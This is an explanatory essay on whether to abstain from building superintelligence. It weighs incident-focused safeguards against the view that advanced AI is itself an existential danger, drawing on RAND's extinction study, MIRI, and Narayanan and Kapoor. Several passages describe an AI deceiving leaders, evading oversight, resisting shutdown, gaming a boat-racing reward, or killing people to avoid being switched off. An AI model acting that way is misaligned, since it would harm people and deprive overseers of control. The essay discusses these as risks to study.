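# Abstaining from advanced AI because of existential risk

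## What abstention means, and when a risk is existential

Some researchers think that superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could end humanity, and that people should therefore not build it, at least for now. Others see no such danger in the technology itself. They think AI matters to human survival mainly because it could help someone cause a pandemic or a war, and that governments and companies can prevent such events one by one while development continues.

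The technology view is that advanced AI is an existential danger in its own right, whatever event it acts through, while the incident view is that the danger lies in specific harmful events. The two views lead to quite different policies. Someone who holds the incident view will want vaccines, checks on who orders synthetic DNA, and arms control. Someone who holds the technology view may welcome these measures but still think they don't address the main problem.

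### Existential risk

The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, kept both parts but specified that the extinction must be premature. The qualification is needed because, as Greaves notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will eventually die out anyway, if only when the universe can no longer support life.

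*The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) defines existential risks as those that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Ord includes extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an inescapable dystopia.

Under these definitions, a catastrophe is existential only if its damage is permanent. Bostrom classes a conventional world war and a ten-year Nazi-style empire as "endurable" risks because, although both would be horrific, humanity could eventually recover. A nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan also counts as endurable, since it might destroy whole cities without permanently ending the prospects of anyone outside them. Ord likewise excludes a new dark age if it is temporary.

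A disaster that kills nearly everyone is hard to classify. Bostrom takes this case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, and that most people would think the opposite. Today, the 99% war would leave about 80 million survivors. It would be the worst event in history, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if their descendants rebuilt. It would be one if they never could, perhaps because earlier generations had used up the coal, oil and ores that are easy to reach.

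Nobody could know in advance which of these would happen, so a catastrophe of that size carries some existential risk but is not by definition an existential catastrophe. If the chance of such a war this century were 10%, and the chance that the survivors never recovered from it were 5%, the existential risk from the war would be 0.5%. Bostrom expects that civilisation would probably rebuild, and he asks anyone who claims otherwise to explain what would stop it.

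Parfit's ranking depends on how one counts people who do not exist yet. If Earth stays habitable for a billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living a century, there is room for 10<sup>16</sup> more lives, over a million times the number of people now alive. An impersonal view counts the value of future lives that may or may not come to exist, so it treats the last 1% of deaths as vastly worse than the first 99%. Most of that difference disappears on a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. Human extinction would still be about as bad as anything can be for those who die in it, but it would no longer be far worse than every other disaster.

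"Risk" here also means probability given what people know at the time. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Although it could not have done so, Bostrom counts the test as the first man-made existential risk because the people who ran it had to act on what they knew then. Disagreements about superintelligence are largely about probabilities of this kind, but no one has a physical calculation that could settle them.

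An existential risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one itself. Great-power war is the standard example, because it could wreck cooperation on other dangers and push states into building weapons they would otherwise not build. A factor's size is the amount it adds to the total risk. If the chance of existential catastrophe this century were 15% as things stand, but 13% if great powers could not go to war, then great-power war would contribute two percentage points. That would make it a bigger problem than any direct risk of one point.

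On the incident view, AI is at most a risk factor. On the technology view, superintelligence is an existential risk, whether it would act through one abrupt event (a decisive risk) or through many smaller harms that weaken society until a shock destroys it (an accumulative risk). Calling AI "only" a risk factor therefore describes how it does harm but gives little indication of how much harm it does.

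### Abstention and its neighbours

Abstention means deliberately not developing a technology that one could develop, either permanently or until stated conditions are met. It could apply, for example, to an AI system, not yet built, that could design new pathogens better than any human laboratory. Several milder policies have similar names.

A government can regulate how an AI system is used by letting a company build it but limiting which requests it may answer or who may log in. The capability still exists, so safety depends on those restrictions holding. Abstention means not building the system, which leaves nothing to restrict.

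A timed pause stops work until a set date, when it resumes whether or not anyone has learned how to make the system safe. Slowing down never stops the work. A tax on computing power, for example, might delay the same system by three years. Either could be worthwhile if people use the extra time well, but neither involves a decision not to build the system.

The idea closest to abstention is what Bostrom in 2002 called differential technological development, which means holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. For pathogens, that means developing vaccines and sensors before weapons. He preferred this to prohibition because he doubted that anyone could stop a feasible technology with large commercial value, at least one that needs no rare materials or large factories. An imperfect ban is good enough for chemicals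 that damage the ozone layer, because a little cheating does only a little harm, but not for a technology where a single breach could cause an existential catastrophe.

He applied the same principle to AI and included superintelligence among the technologies to promote, even though he also listed "badly programmed superintelligence" among the ways humanity could go extinct. He reasoned that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway, and that a superintelligence that arrived early could help with the other risks. Anyone who argues for abstention has to reject at least one of those two premises.

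Abstention may be permanent or conditional, and the difference matters under Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe. His definition includes permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never comes near the highest level of technology it could have reached. One of his examples is a stable global regime that blocks further technological change. A worldwide and permanent renunciation of AI might therefore be an existential catastrophe itself, even if it was meant to prevent one. Plenty of people would reject this conclusion by denying that technology is the right measure of what humanity could become. Conditional abstention mostly avoids the problem, since it allows AI to be developed later. But it becomes permanent in practice if nobody can ever satisfy the conditions, or if no institution has the authority to declare them satisfied.

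Recent proposals are mostly conditional. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, for example, calls for a prohibition until there is strong public support and scientific agreement on safety. Legislators took up related ideas in bills in 2026.

Abstention can also be unilateral, where one company or state holds back while others go on, or collective, where everyone who could build the technology holds back. The United States abstained unilaterally when it gave up developing biological weapons without asking for anything in return, and a 1972 treaty extended the commitment to other states. Unilateral and collective abstention can have very different effects when a technology endangers everyone wherever it is built. If five laboratories are equally likely to cause the disaster and one stops, most of the danger remains, and the other four may take over its share.

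### From relinquishment to a ban on superintelligence

The modern argument began with *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an article in *Wired*. Bill Joy was co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, so he was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology. He worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (manipulating matter at the atomic scale) and robotics. Nuclear weapons had required scarce materials and large protected programmes. Joy argued that the newer technologies would put mass destruction within reach of small groups who had only the knowledge, and that their products could copy themselves, whereas a bomb goes off only once.

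Joy proposed what he called relinquishment, in which people would agree not to develop the most dangerous technologies and would stop seeking some of the knowledge that leads to them. He turned to this after ruling out defence. Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, had proposed a kind of artificial immune system for the biosphere to catch dangerous self-copying machines. Joy objected that such a shield could malfunction and attack the biosphere itself, and that defences against the other technologies would be at least as dangerous as the technologies themselves. He thought verifying relinquishment would be difficult but possible. It would need inspections on an unprecedented scale, inside commercial firms with secrets to protect, and he expected strong resistance.

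His forecasts have a mixed record. He thought a breakthrough to nanotechnological "assemblers", machines able to build almost anything atom by atom, was quite likely within 20 years, but it did not happen. A society that had relinquished nanotechnology because of that forecast would have made a sacrifice to protect itself from something that was not about to happen. He also thought that an intelligent robot might be possible by 2030, which looks much less fanciful now than it did then.

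The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, answered within months. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) agreed that the dangers were real and that some relinquishment was justified, but disagreed about how much. He argued that nanotechnology results from a general trend towards smaller devices, which many groups pursue for unrelated reasons, so nobody could cancel it like a single project. The knowledge that yields a new pathogen also yields cancer treatments. A ban on the whole field, he argued, would deprive patients of treatments and drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would have a monopoly on it. He favoured "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a professional rule against building physical devices that can replicate in the natural environment, together with regulation and technical defences.

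Kurzweil's test case was the computer virus. People had feared that viruses would destroy computer networks, but defences developed alongside them, and he put the damage at less than a tenth of 1% of the benefit from computers. This is weak evidence about existential risk, because those defences improved as engineers studied each attack after it happened, and nobody would be left to study human extinction. Kurzweil granted that computer viruses are rarely deadly, but replied that people would respond far more intensely to a threat that was. That may be true, but a more intense response would help only if it came before the first disaster.

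His point about scope has lasted better. A ban on superintelligence that left present-day AI in use would be fine-grained in his sense, at least in principle. He and Joy disagreed about whether anyone can draw such a line in practice, and that question arises again here because the same research advances both kinds of AI.

Nearly two decades later Bostrom illustrated the general worry by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. *How vulnerable is the world?*, which he wrote with van der Merwe, describes most of the balls drawn so far as white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one, though *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) suggests that the European inventions that made ocean travel and conquest possible were something like a black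 ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia.

Humanity's clean record so far doesn't prove that the urn is safe. If one major invention in a thousand were a black ball and each draw were independent, humanity would still have a 37% chance of making a thousand draws without meeting one. These numbers are invented, and the urn may hold no black balls.

*The vulnerable world hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) proposes that there is a level of technology at which civilisation "almost certainly gets devastated by default". Devastation is a lower bar than existential catastrophe, since the death of 15% of the world's population would qualify. The default is a world with little power to police people before they act, little global governance, and at least a few people willing to do terrible things. Bostrom's general remedy is to change those conditions through far stronger preventive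 policing and global governance. The hypothesis therefore fits awkwardly with abstention. It gives a reason to stop developing new technologies, but no way to tell which one would be devastating before it is invented, and enforcing a decision to stop might require the same surveillance as preventive policing.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the book argues that the builders of a superhuman AI would, by default, lose control of it. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) outlines the argument. It argues that AI progress has no reason to stop at the human level, and that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, since solving problems over a long period is nearly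 the same thing as pursuing a goal. Those goals would very likely be the wrong ones, which would make the superintelligence lethal. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction at upward of 90% unless there is an aggressive policy response soon.

That judgement rests on an argument, since there are no past superintelligences to count, and other worried experts are less certain. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, has put the risk at 10% over 20 years on one occasion and at more than 50% on another. Although the book's title is absolute, MIRI's claim applies to superintelligence built with anything like current understanding and methods, so the conclusion is conditional abstention.

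Abstention is also collective. In *Take Action*, MIRI calls for an international "off-switch", meaning the agreements, policies and physical infrastructure needed to shut down hazardous AI projects. Malo Bourgon of MIRI told Canadian parliamentarians, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that the aim is to have the option of a shutdown if the political will appears, and that building the off-switch does not yet mean using it. Yudkowsky wants an actual shutdown. He told the *New York Times* that he would call the book a success if it contributed to an effective treaty shutting AI down, and that anything else would be a "sad little consolation prize", according to The Decoder's *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” researchers warn*.

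As of December 2026 nobody has built a superintelligence, but the leading AI companies are openly working towards systems that can do anything a human can do. In 2023 AI systems still struggled with basic reasoning. By September 2025, according to AI Frontiers, they were drafting legal briefs, solving advanced mathematical problems and diagnosing illnesses at expert level, and progress since then has been fast. In April 2026, MIRI's *Summary* (2026) described humanity as apparently close to AI that is better than human experts across all domains. Joy asked people to give up machines he expected in about thirty years, whereas abstaining from superintelligence now would interrupt work already under way.

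## The case that the danger lies in specific incidents

People who hold the incident view would let that work continue. They would put the effort into guarding whatever an AI, or a person using one, could turn against large numbers of people. Their argument has four steps:

1. AI can end humanity only through some physical means, such as a weapon, a disease or a change in the climate.
2. People can name each of these means and guard it.
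3. A guard works whoever the attacker is, whether a state, a terrorist group or an AI.
4. Governments should therefore regulate particular uses of AI and protect the likely targets, but leave the technology itself alone.

Few defenders of the view spell out all four steps, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The claim about physical means is nearly obvious if the catastrophe is extinction, because something has to kill people. It is less obvious for other existential outcomes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists permanent human disempowerment alongside extinction and irreversible collapse. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the research organisation RAND, has modelled how people could gradually lose the ability to set and pursue their own aims. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), he warns that there might be no clear moment when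 this happens, and that it might even feel like a relief as decisions got easier, until AI had shaped every option people were choosing between. Guarding weapons would not prevent this. A defender of the incident view can reply that rules on particular uses of AI would still help, or can limit the argument to extinction.

Defending against every means of attack requires a complete list of them and defenses that work. Researchers can test a defense, but they can't prove that the list is complete, and a superintelligence might find one that nobody had listed. The best they can do is search hard for ways AI could cause extinction.

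It seems plausible that some safeguards work against any attacker. A check on orders for synthetic DNA can flag the same sequence whoever places the order. This is less plausible when the safeguard is a person whom a clever attacker could fool. Tests in which AI systems attack defences designed for human attackers would provide good evidence.

Even if all of this holds, the conclusion follows only if governments can also put the guards in place in time and with less sacrifice than abstention would require.

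### Searching for a way to kill everyone

The most direct search for an extinction scenario is RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, Lathrop and Alvin Moon started from the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to refute it. Vermeer explains in *Scientific American*'s *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they thought humans were too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed for AI to kill them all. They asked only whether an AI could kill every human, not whether it would try, and did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

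The RAND team examined nuclear war, pathogens and geoengineering, which is deliberate, very large-scale interference with the climate. *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), an article in The Sociable that quotes the study at length, describes three ways the team considered that AI might start a nuclear war. A government might give AI a role in its launch decisions, an AI might deceive leaders with propaganda or false technical data, or it might break into the systems that control the weapons. The team found no plausible way for any of these to cause extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, Vermeer expects some people would survive and might rebuild. There are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

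Pathogens came closer to being an extinction threat. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 4,000 survivors, an AI would have to kill all but about one person in two million. The team thought nearly total lethality was probably achievable, but communities would isolate themselves once they noticed the outbreak, and the AI would have to reach them too. The team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk or rule it out.

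Geoengineering gave the most worrying result. Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, because people could move as far as the poles. But some gases warm the planet far more strongly than carbon dioxide, and an attacker who secretly produced enough of them could leave nowhere habitable. The paper calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", as The Sociable reports, but adds that it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in it.

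The study is less reassuring than it first appears, because the hypothesis survived for nuclear weapons but was left undecided for pathogens and may have failed for geoengineering. The study also notes that an attacker might combine methods. A pathogen would not need to be as lethal if nuclear weapons then struck the surviving population centres, and a small remaining population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

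The study's standard was also stricter than the definition of existential risk, since even a permanent collapse with 800,000 survivors would count in favour of its hypothesis. The team chose three threats that people already regard as existential, so the study gives little information about ways to cause extinction that nobody has thought of.

Vermeer's team identified four requirements for an AI to cause human extinction. It would need to have extinction as an objective, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade or deceive humans for long enough to avoid being stopped, and keep operating after the people who maintained it were dead. Vermeer reports that the team concluded the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing.

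The four requirements are probably not independent. A system that was very good at long-term planning would also tend to be better at deceiving people, gaining access to machinery and running it without help. Suppose, to use made-up figures, that an AI had a 50% chance of acquiring each of the four. Its chance of acquiring them all would be about 6% if they were independent, but 50% if they came together or not at all. A long list of requirements therefore does not necessarily make an outcome unlikely. Of the four, the objective is the least likely to come with greater capability. Vermeer himself thinks it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally, and notes that developers have already observed AI capable of scheming and deception.

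The largest obstacle today is the need to operate without people, since power stations and data centres depend on human workers. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of opinions about AI risk, includes a sceptic who expects superintelligence to arrive before AI can sustain itself. On this view, an AI that brought down civilisation would stop working too, and some humans would outlive it. One reply, from the Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, is that an AI could take control first and kill people later, when it no longer needed them.

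Vermeer accepts that AI development could lead to extinction but still rejects a shutdown. He argues that shutting AI down makes sense only if people care little about its benefits, and he thinks they care a great deal. He does not think they should give up those benefits to avoid a possible but highly uncertain catastrophe. He supports funding AI safety research, reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most dangerous greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance. The other three measures would also protect people from disasters unrelated to AI.

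The study does not establish this conclusion. It examines whether an AI could cause extinction, while the case against a shutdown depends on how likely that is and how much the benefits are worth. Someone could accept all the study's findings and still favour abstention because they expect AI to develop the four capabilities.

### A person with an AI

RAND researchers concluded that none of their three scenarios would plausibly end in extinction unless a person or an AI system intended it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) distinguishes the danger of accidents and misuse from the danger that AI systems will adopt their own goals. Many sceptics think that misuse deserves most of the attention.

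Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, gave an early version of this argument. Whatever harm a rogue AI might do, they wrote, a "rogue human" with AI's help is far more likely to do it at a much earlier stage. The reasoning is that an AI acting alone would need a harmful goal, access to equipment and a way to stop people from switching it off. A human attacker already has the goal and can buy the equipment, so a much weaker AI would be enough to supply what the attacker lacks.

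This is a good argument about timing, but the earliest danger need not be the largest. Very few people want to kill everyone, themselves included. One of the sceptics in *Why They Disagree* argues that even groups capable of making biological weapons avoid them, partly because they could not protect themselves. A human attacker is therefore more likely to cause a terrible disaster than an existential catastrophe. Lazar and colleagues said other risks were as important as extinction and much more urgent, though they did not deny that a future AI might wipe out humanity. They also said that AI executives who warned of extinction were proposing regulations that would strengthen their own position. Like supporters of abstention, they asked whether a democratic majority anywhere wants "god-like AI".

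Nobody can misuse an AI that hasn't been built, so the possibility of misuse doesn't show that guarding targets is better than withholding the technology. Which is better depends on how much AI adds to what an attacker could already do. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think it adds little for biological weapons. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because information about such weapons is already widely available online. The obstacles are materials, equipment and practical skill, and restricting access to materials and equipment works with or without AI. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they grant that AI may lower some of the information barriers.

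Even a modest reduction in those barriers could matter a lot if it reached enough people. Suppose that 10,000 people could carry out a certain attack today, and that one in a million of them would want to. The expected number of attackers is 0.01, so with a safeguard that stops 99% of attempts, the chance of a successful attack is about 0.01%. If AI raised the number of capable people to ten million, there would be ten attackers on average, and the chance that at least one got past the same safeguard would be nearly 10%. To return the risk to its original level, the safeguard would have to stop all but one in 100,000 attempts. These numbers are invented, and Narayanan and Kapoor would say that the need for practical skill keeps the number of capable people far below ten million. But a safeguard that is adequate today may become inadequate if AI enables many more people to attempt an attack.

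### Guarding the target

Narayanan and Kapoor offer the most developed alternative to restricting the technology. They call AI "normal", like electricity and the internet, because they expect it to transform society, but over decades and under human control. They mainly recommend resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage when it does.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that developers cannot build a model that is impossible to misuse, because whether a request is harmful depends on information the model doesn't have. Their example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into revealing passwords. Writing a persuasive email to a named employee is a normal marketing task. It becomes part of a crime when an attacker combines the email with other steps, and the model doesn't have access to the whole plan. A model that refused all such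 requests to avoid helping criminals would be useless to honest customers. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore put the main defences outside the model, in email filters, secure browsers and staff training. For biological weapons, they likewise propose intervening when people buy the materials.

The strongest evidence for resilience comes from computer security. Programs that search for software flaws have outperformed humans for years, and anyone can download them. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the internet survived because defenders used the same programs to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Governments also tried to restrict encryption software, arguing that criminals would use it. They eventually dropped most of those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce.

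Still, Kapoor and Narayanan do not claim that the process was painless. For a time in the early internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk, because many of these have weak defences. The larger difficulty, which also applies to Kurzweil's comparison with computer viruses, is that computer defences improved through successful attacks. Engineers can also fix a flaw in a program within days and send the fix to every user, but nobody can do that for people's immune systems.

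People working on biosecurity therefore have less practice to draw on. Kapoor and Narayanan propose screening synthetic biology orders, tracking access to dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to look for gaps by attempting misuse themselves. RAND has rehearsed a biological crisis in exercises set just after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do nearly everything a human mind can. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to prepare governments for an AI-enabled biological threat, including better biological surveillance, early warning, and monitoring of how dangerous AI capabilities spread. These proposals support the idea that safeguards are possible, but also suggest that important ones are not yet good enough.

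Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have underinvested in resilience. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and they say the US federal government is not known for being good at this. A fair comparison would therefore consider both abstention and resilience as governments would really carry them out. Kapoor and Narayanan mostly compare a flawed version of restriction with resilience that does not yet exist, although they acknowledge that building it will be hard.

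Their objections to restriction concern what they call nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI. They argue that:

- The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and costs keep falling, so enforcement would have to become steadily harsher.
- Models that anyone can download are only months behind the best private ones, so restrictions would buy little time.
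- If everyone depends on a few approved models, one flaw can affect them all, much as computer worms once spread through the many machines running Microsoft Windows.
- A society that relies on keeping AI out of the wrong hands will be badly prepared when a model leaks or training suddenly gets cheaper.

Only some of these count against abstention. If nobody builds a superintelligence, there are no approved ones for everyone to depend on and none to leak. But enforcement is at least as hard, because enforcers have to stop the best-funded companies and states as well as everyone else.

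### Whether an AI would be a different kind of attacker

Safeguards that stop human criminals might not stop a superintelligence, so the incident view needs some reason to think that AI will not become a wholly new kind of attacker. In *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, offers several.

Mueller sees three fallacies in fears of general AI. The first is to treat "general intelligence" as a well-defined quantity that a machine could have without limit, although researchers do not agree on what it is. The second is to assume that a machine with more computing power will start to act autonomously, although people always train or direct it towards a goal. The third is to assume that intelligence brings physical power, although a data centre cannot handle physical objects and needs people to supply its electricity. According to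 Georgia Tech's account of the research, Mueller also thinks that physical limits on machines' size and computing power would prevent an all-powerful AI.

The point about definitions is correct but limited, because a machine could be dangerous even if nobody agreed on whether to call it generally intelligent. Mueller's point about autonomy is more important. He supports it with the example of an AI trained on a boat-racing game, which learned to go round in circles because that scored more points than finishing the race. Mueller sees this as a fault in the scoring, which programmers can correct, and not as a sign that the machine has a will of its own.

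Others draw different lessons from the same boat. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) uses it to explain why superintelligence would be dangerous, since a system that follows its instructions literally can cause great harm without any will of its own. Narayanan and Kapoor think an agent designed this way would be more useless than dangerous in the real world. They all agree on what happened in the game but disagree about whether people would notice a similar fault in a much more capable system in time to correct it. Mueller's answer depends on people noticing in time.

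Narayanan and Kapoor avoid arguing about intelligence by separating capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they argue that a catastrophe would require capable systems to gain great power and use it against human interests. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that such systems will gain that power, so they try to make the systems' goals safe. Narayanan and Kapoor would focus on keeping AI systems from gaining it, by giving each system only the access its task requires, monitoring what it does and building in automatic cut-offs.

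Narayanan and Kapoor also expect ordinary caution to prevent much of the harm. A robot that took literally an instruction to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them or ignore traffic laws, but its owners would switch it off long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. A system that behaved well only until it had enough power would be harder to catch. They treat this as an important engineering problem, and they think defenders have the advantage because defenders can inspect the system's internal workings and use other AI systems to help.

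Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends heavily on how well AI can persuade people. They predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They noted that subjects in existing experiments had little at stake, such as a £20 bonus they could give to charity, so the results revealed little about whether an AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous. If the prediction is right, a person who can resist a human fraudster can probably resist an AI. If it is wrong, many safeguards will fail at once, because people operate most of them. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, even though governments' use of AI in nuclear decisions is one of the routes that RAND examined.

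They call catastrophic misalignment (an AI causing a catastrophe by acting against its developers' or users' intentions) a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could find out. Similarly, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. The comparison supports more research. Unlike an asteroid, however, AI could become more dangerous while researchers study whether it is safe, because companies continue to build more capable systems.

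Some sceptics relied on claims about AI's capabilities that are now outdated. In July 2025 Brookings reported that the returns from scaling AI training were diminishing, and that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as a normal human technician. AI agents now do a growing share of the research at leading AI companies. According to Georgia Tech's account of Mueller's work, fast calculation did not make AI capable of complex problem-solving, but AI has since solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor described AI's effect on real software engineering as apparently modest, but AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

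These changes weaken some arguments more than others. The Brookings commentary also judged that building superintelligence would be extremely risky until researchers made progress on alignment. It recommended focusing on more urgent problems because there was "plenty of time". Without that assumption, its reasoning supports caution. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is less affected, because they never claimed that capabilities would stop growing. They still defend a narrower limit on what AI can do. An August 2026 essay listed in *At a glance*, their guide to their newsletter, argues from early evidence in two case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

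Today's AI systems still fall short of what RAND's scenarios require. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that these systems could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to get much better at long-term autonomous planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. But Axios also notes recent cases in which AI agents acted autonomously and maliciously, which weakens the claim that AI only carries out instructions.

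### What the view would forbid

On the incident view, the law should not stop a company from training a system better than every human expert in every field. The company could also make the system larger, use it to design a successor and perhaps publish it for anyone to download. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend encouraging open releases, but cautiously, because they acknowledge that such releases could make a superintelligence harder to control if their view of AI is wrong.

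The prohibitions begin when someone connects the system to something important. Mueller would leave these rules to the authorities that already know each field. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration would oversee AI in medicine, and copyright law would cover training data. Someone who wanted to guard against RAND's three means of extinction would add a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, and inspections of factories that could make the most dangerous greenhouse gases. Existing laws forbid fraud, hacking and terrorism, with or without AI.

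The incident view still allows for some obligations on AI developers. Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency requirements, audits, whistleblower protection and compulsory reporting of adverse events. They regard voluntary testing before release as a fairly mild intervention that could give defenders time to prepare. They resist "extraordinary" interventions, which act on anticipated harm before anyone has demonstrated it, restrict people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypass the normal processes of government. The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs.

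A ban on building superintelligence would clearly have the first feature. Whether it had the second would depend on where the danger comes from. If it comes from criminals who misuse the system, the ban restricts a company for what other people might do, whereas the company is directly responsible if the danger comes from the system it builds. The third would depend on how the ban was enacted, since a law that a legislature had debated and passed would be less extraordinary in this sense than an emergency order.

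Rules on use are hardest to apply inside the AI companies. A company that uses its own system to develop the next one doesn't need to sell medicine, order DNA or run a power station to do so, so no sector's regulator has an obvious reason to inspect it. If the danger lies in specific incidents, this gap is tolerable, because harm can come only later, through something that other people protect.

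## The case that advanced AI is a danger in its own right

People who hold the technology view think the same gap could be fatal. They worry about what a system far more capable than any human could do while still inside the company that built it. Protecting hospitals and power stations helps only if the system attacks them.

Written out as premises, their argument is:

1. Machines far more capable than humans are possible, and companies are trying to build them.
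2. Such a machine may have goals that differ from human ones.
3. It would choose its own means of reaching those goals, and would try others when people blocked the first.
4. People can guard only the means they have thought of.
5. Guarding a list of means therefore does not remove the danger.

The possibility of such machines is the least controversial part of the case. Mueller is surely right that physics limits what a computer can do, but that limit is unlikely to be close to the abilities of the human brain, which has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces the worry about such machines to the novelist Samuel Butler, who alluded in 1863 to machines dominating humanity. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, warned against giving machines purposes that do not match what people want.

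The premise about goals usually rests on what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's intelligence and its final goals can vary independently. A very intelligent machine could therefore have good, terrible or pointless goals. The thesis rules out the idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out for itself that it ought to be kind, but it shows only that bad goals are possible, not that they are likely.

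The orthogonality thesis can't establish how likely the danger is without a further claim about how developers train AI. The usual claim is that training rewards behaviour, and that many different goals can produce the same good behaviour while people are watching. The fault in the boat-racing system was easy to see, but people disagree about whether developers would catch a fault in a far more capable system. Optimists point out that developers can retrain a faulty system and learn from its weaker predecessors. This disagreement explains much of the gap between MIRI's 90% and Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the true risk may be zero.

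A goal that sounds harmless and involves no hostility toward people might be dangerous too. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, very different final goals call for some of the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. Bostrom's well-known example is a superintelligence told to make as many paperclips as possible. It might kill people so that they could not turn it off, or use their bodies as raw material. In a similar example, which the textbook writers Russell and Norvig attribute to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, a machine told to prove a mathematical theorem takes over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers.

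Both stories give the machine a task that can absorb unlimited resources. A machine told to make 100 paperclips and then stop would have far less use for the rest of the planet's resources, although it might still resist being switched off before it finished. Companies mostly ask their systems to carry out limited tasks, and it is an open question whether a system that is good at millions of limited tasks ends up with any overall goal. Kasirzadeh calls the dangerous steps only "putatively" rational.

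The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit based in Amsterdam, avoids much of this dispute by focusing on capability. It argues that once an AI can take control from humanity, the danger exists whether the AI has bad goals of its own or a person supplies them. This claim is easier to accept than a prediction about what training will produce. It also gives some support to the incident view, because a company can at least try to keep malicious people away from its system.

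The premise about means weakens the incident view most. An intelligent opponent, unlike an asteroid, can take into account that people have stocked a shelter. Sceptics ask what the opponent would actually do, and RAND's researchers tried to find out. Defenders of the technology view think we can predict the outcome without knowing the answer. A beginner who plays chess against a strong computer can be confident of losing but can't predict its moves, since anyone who could would play just as well.

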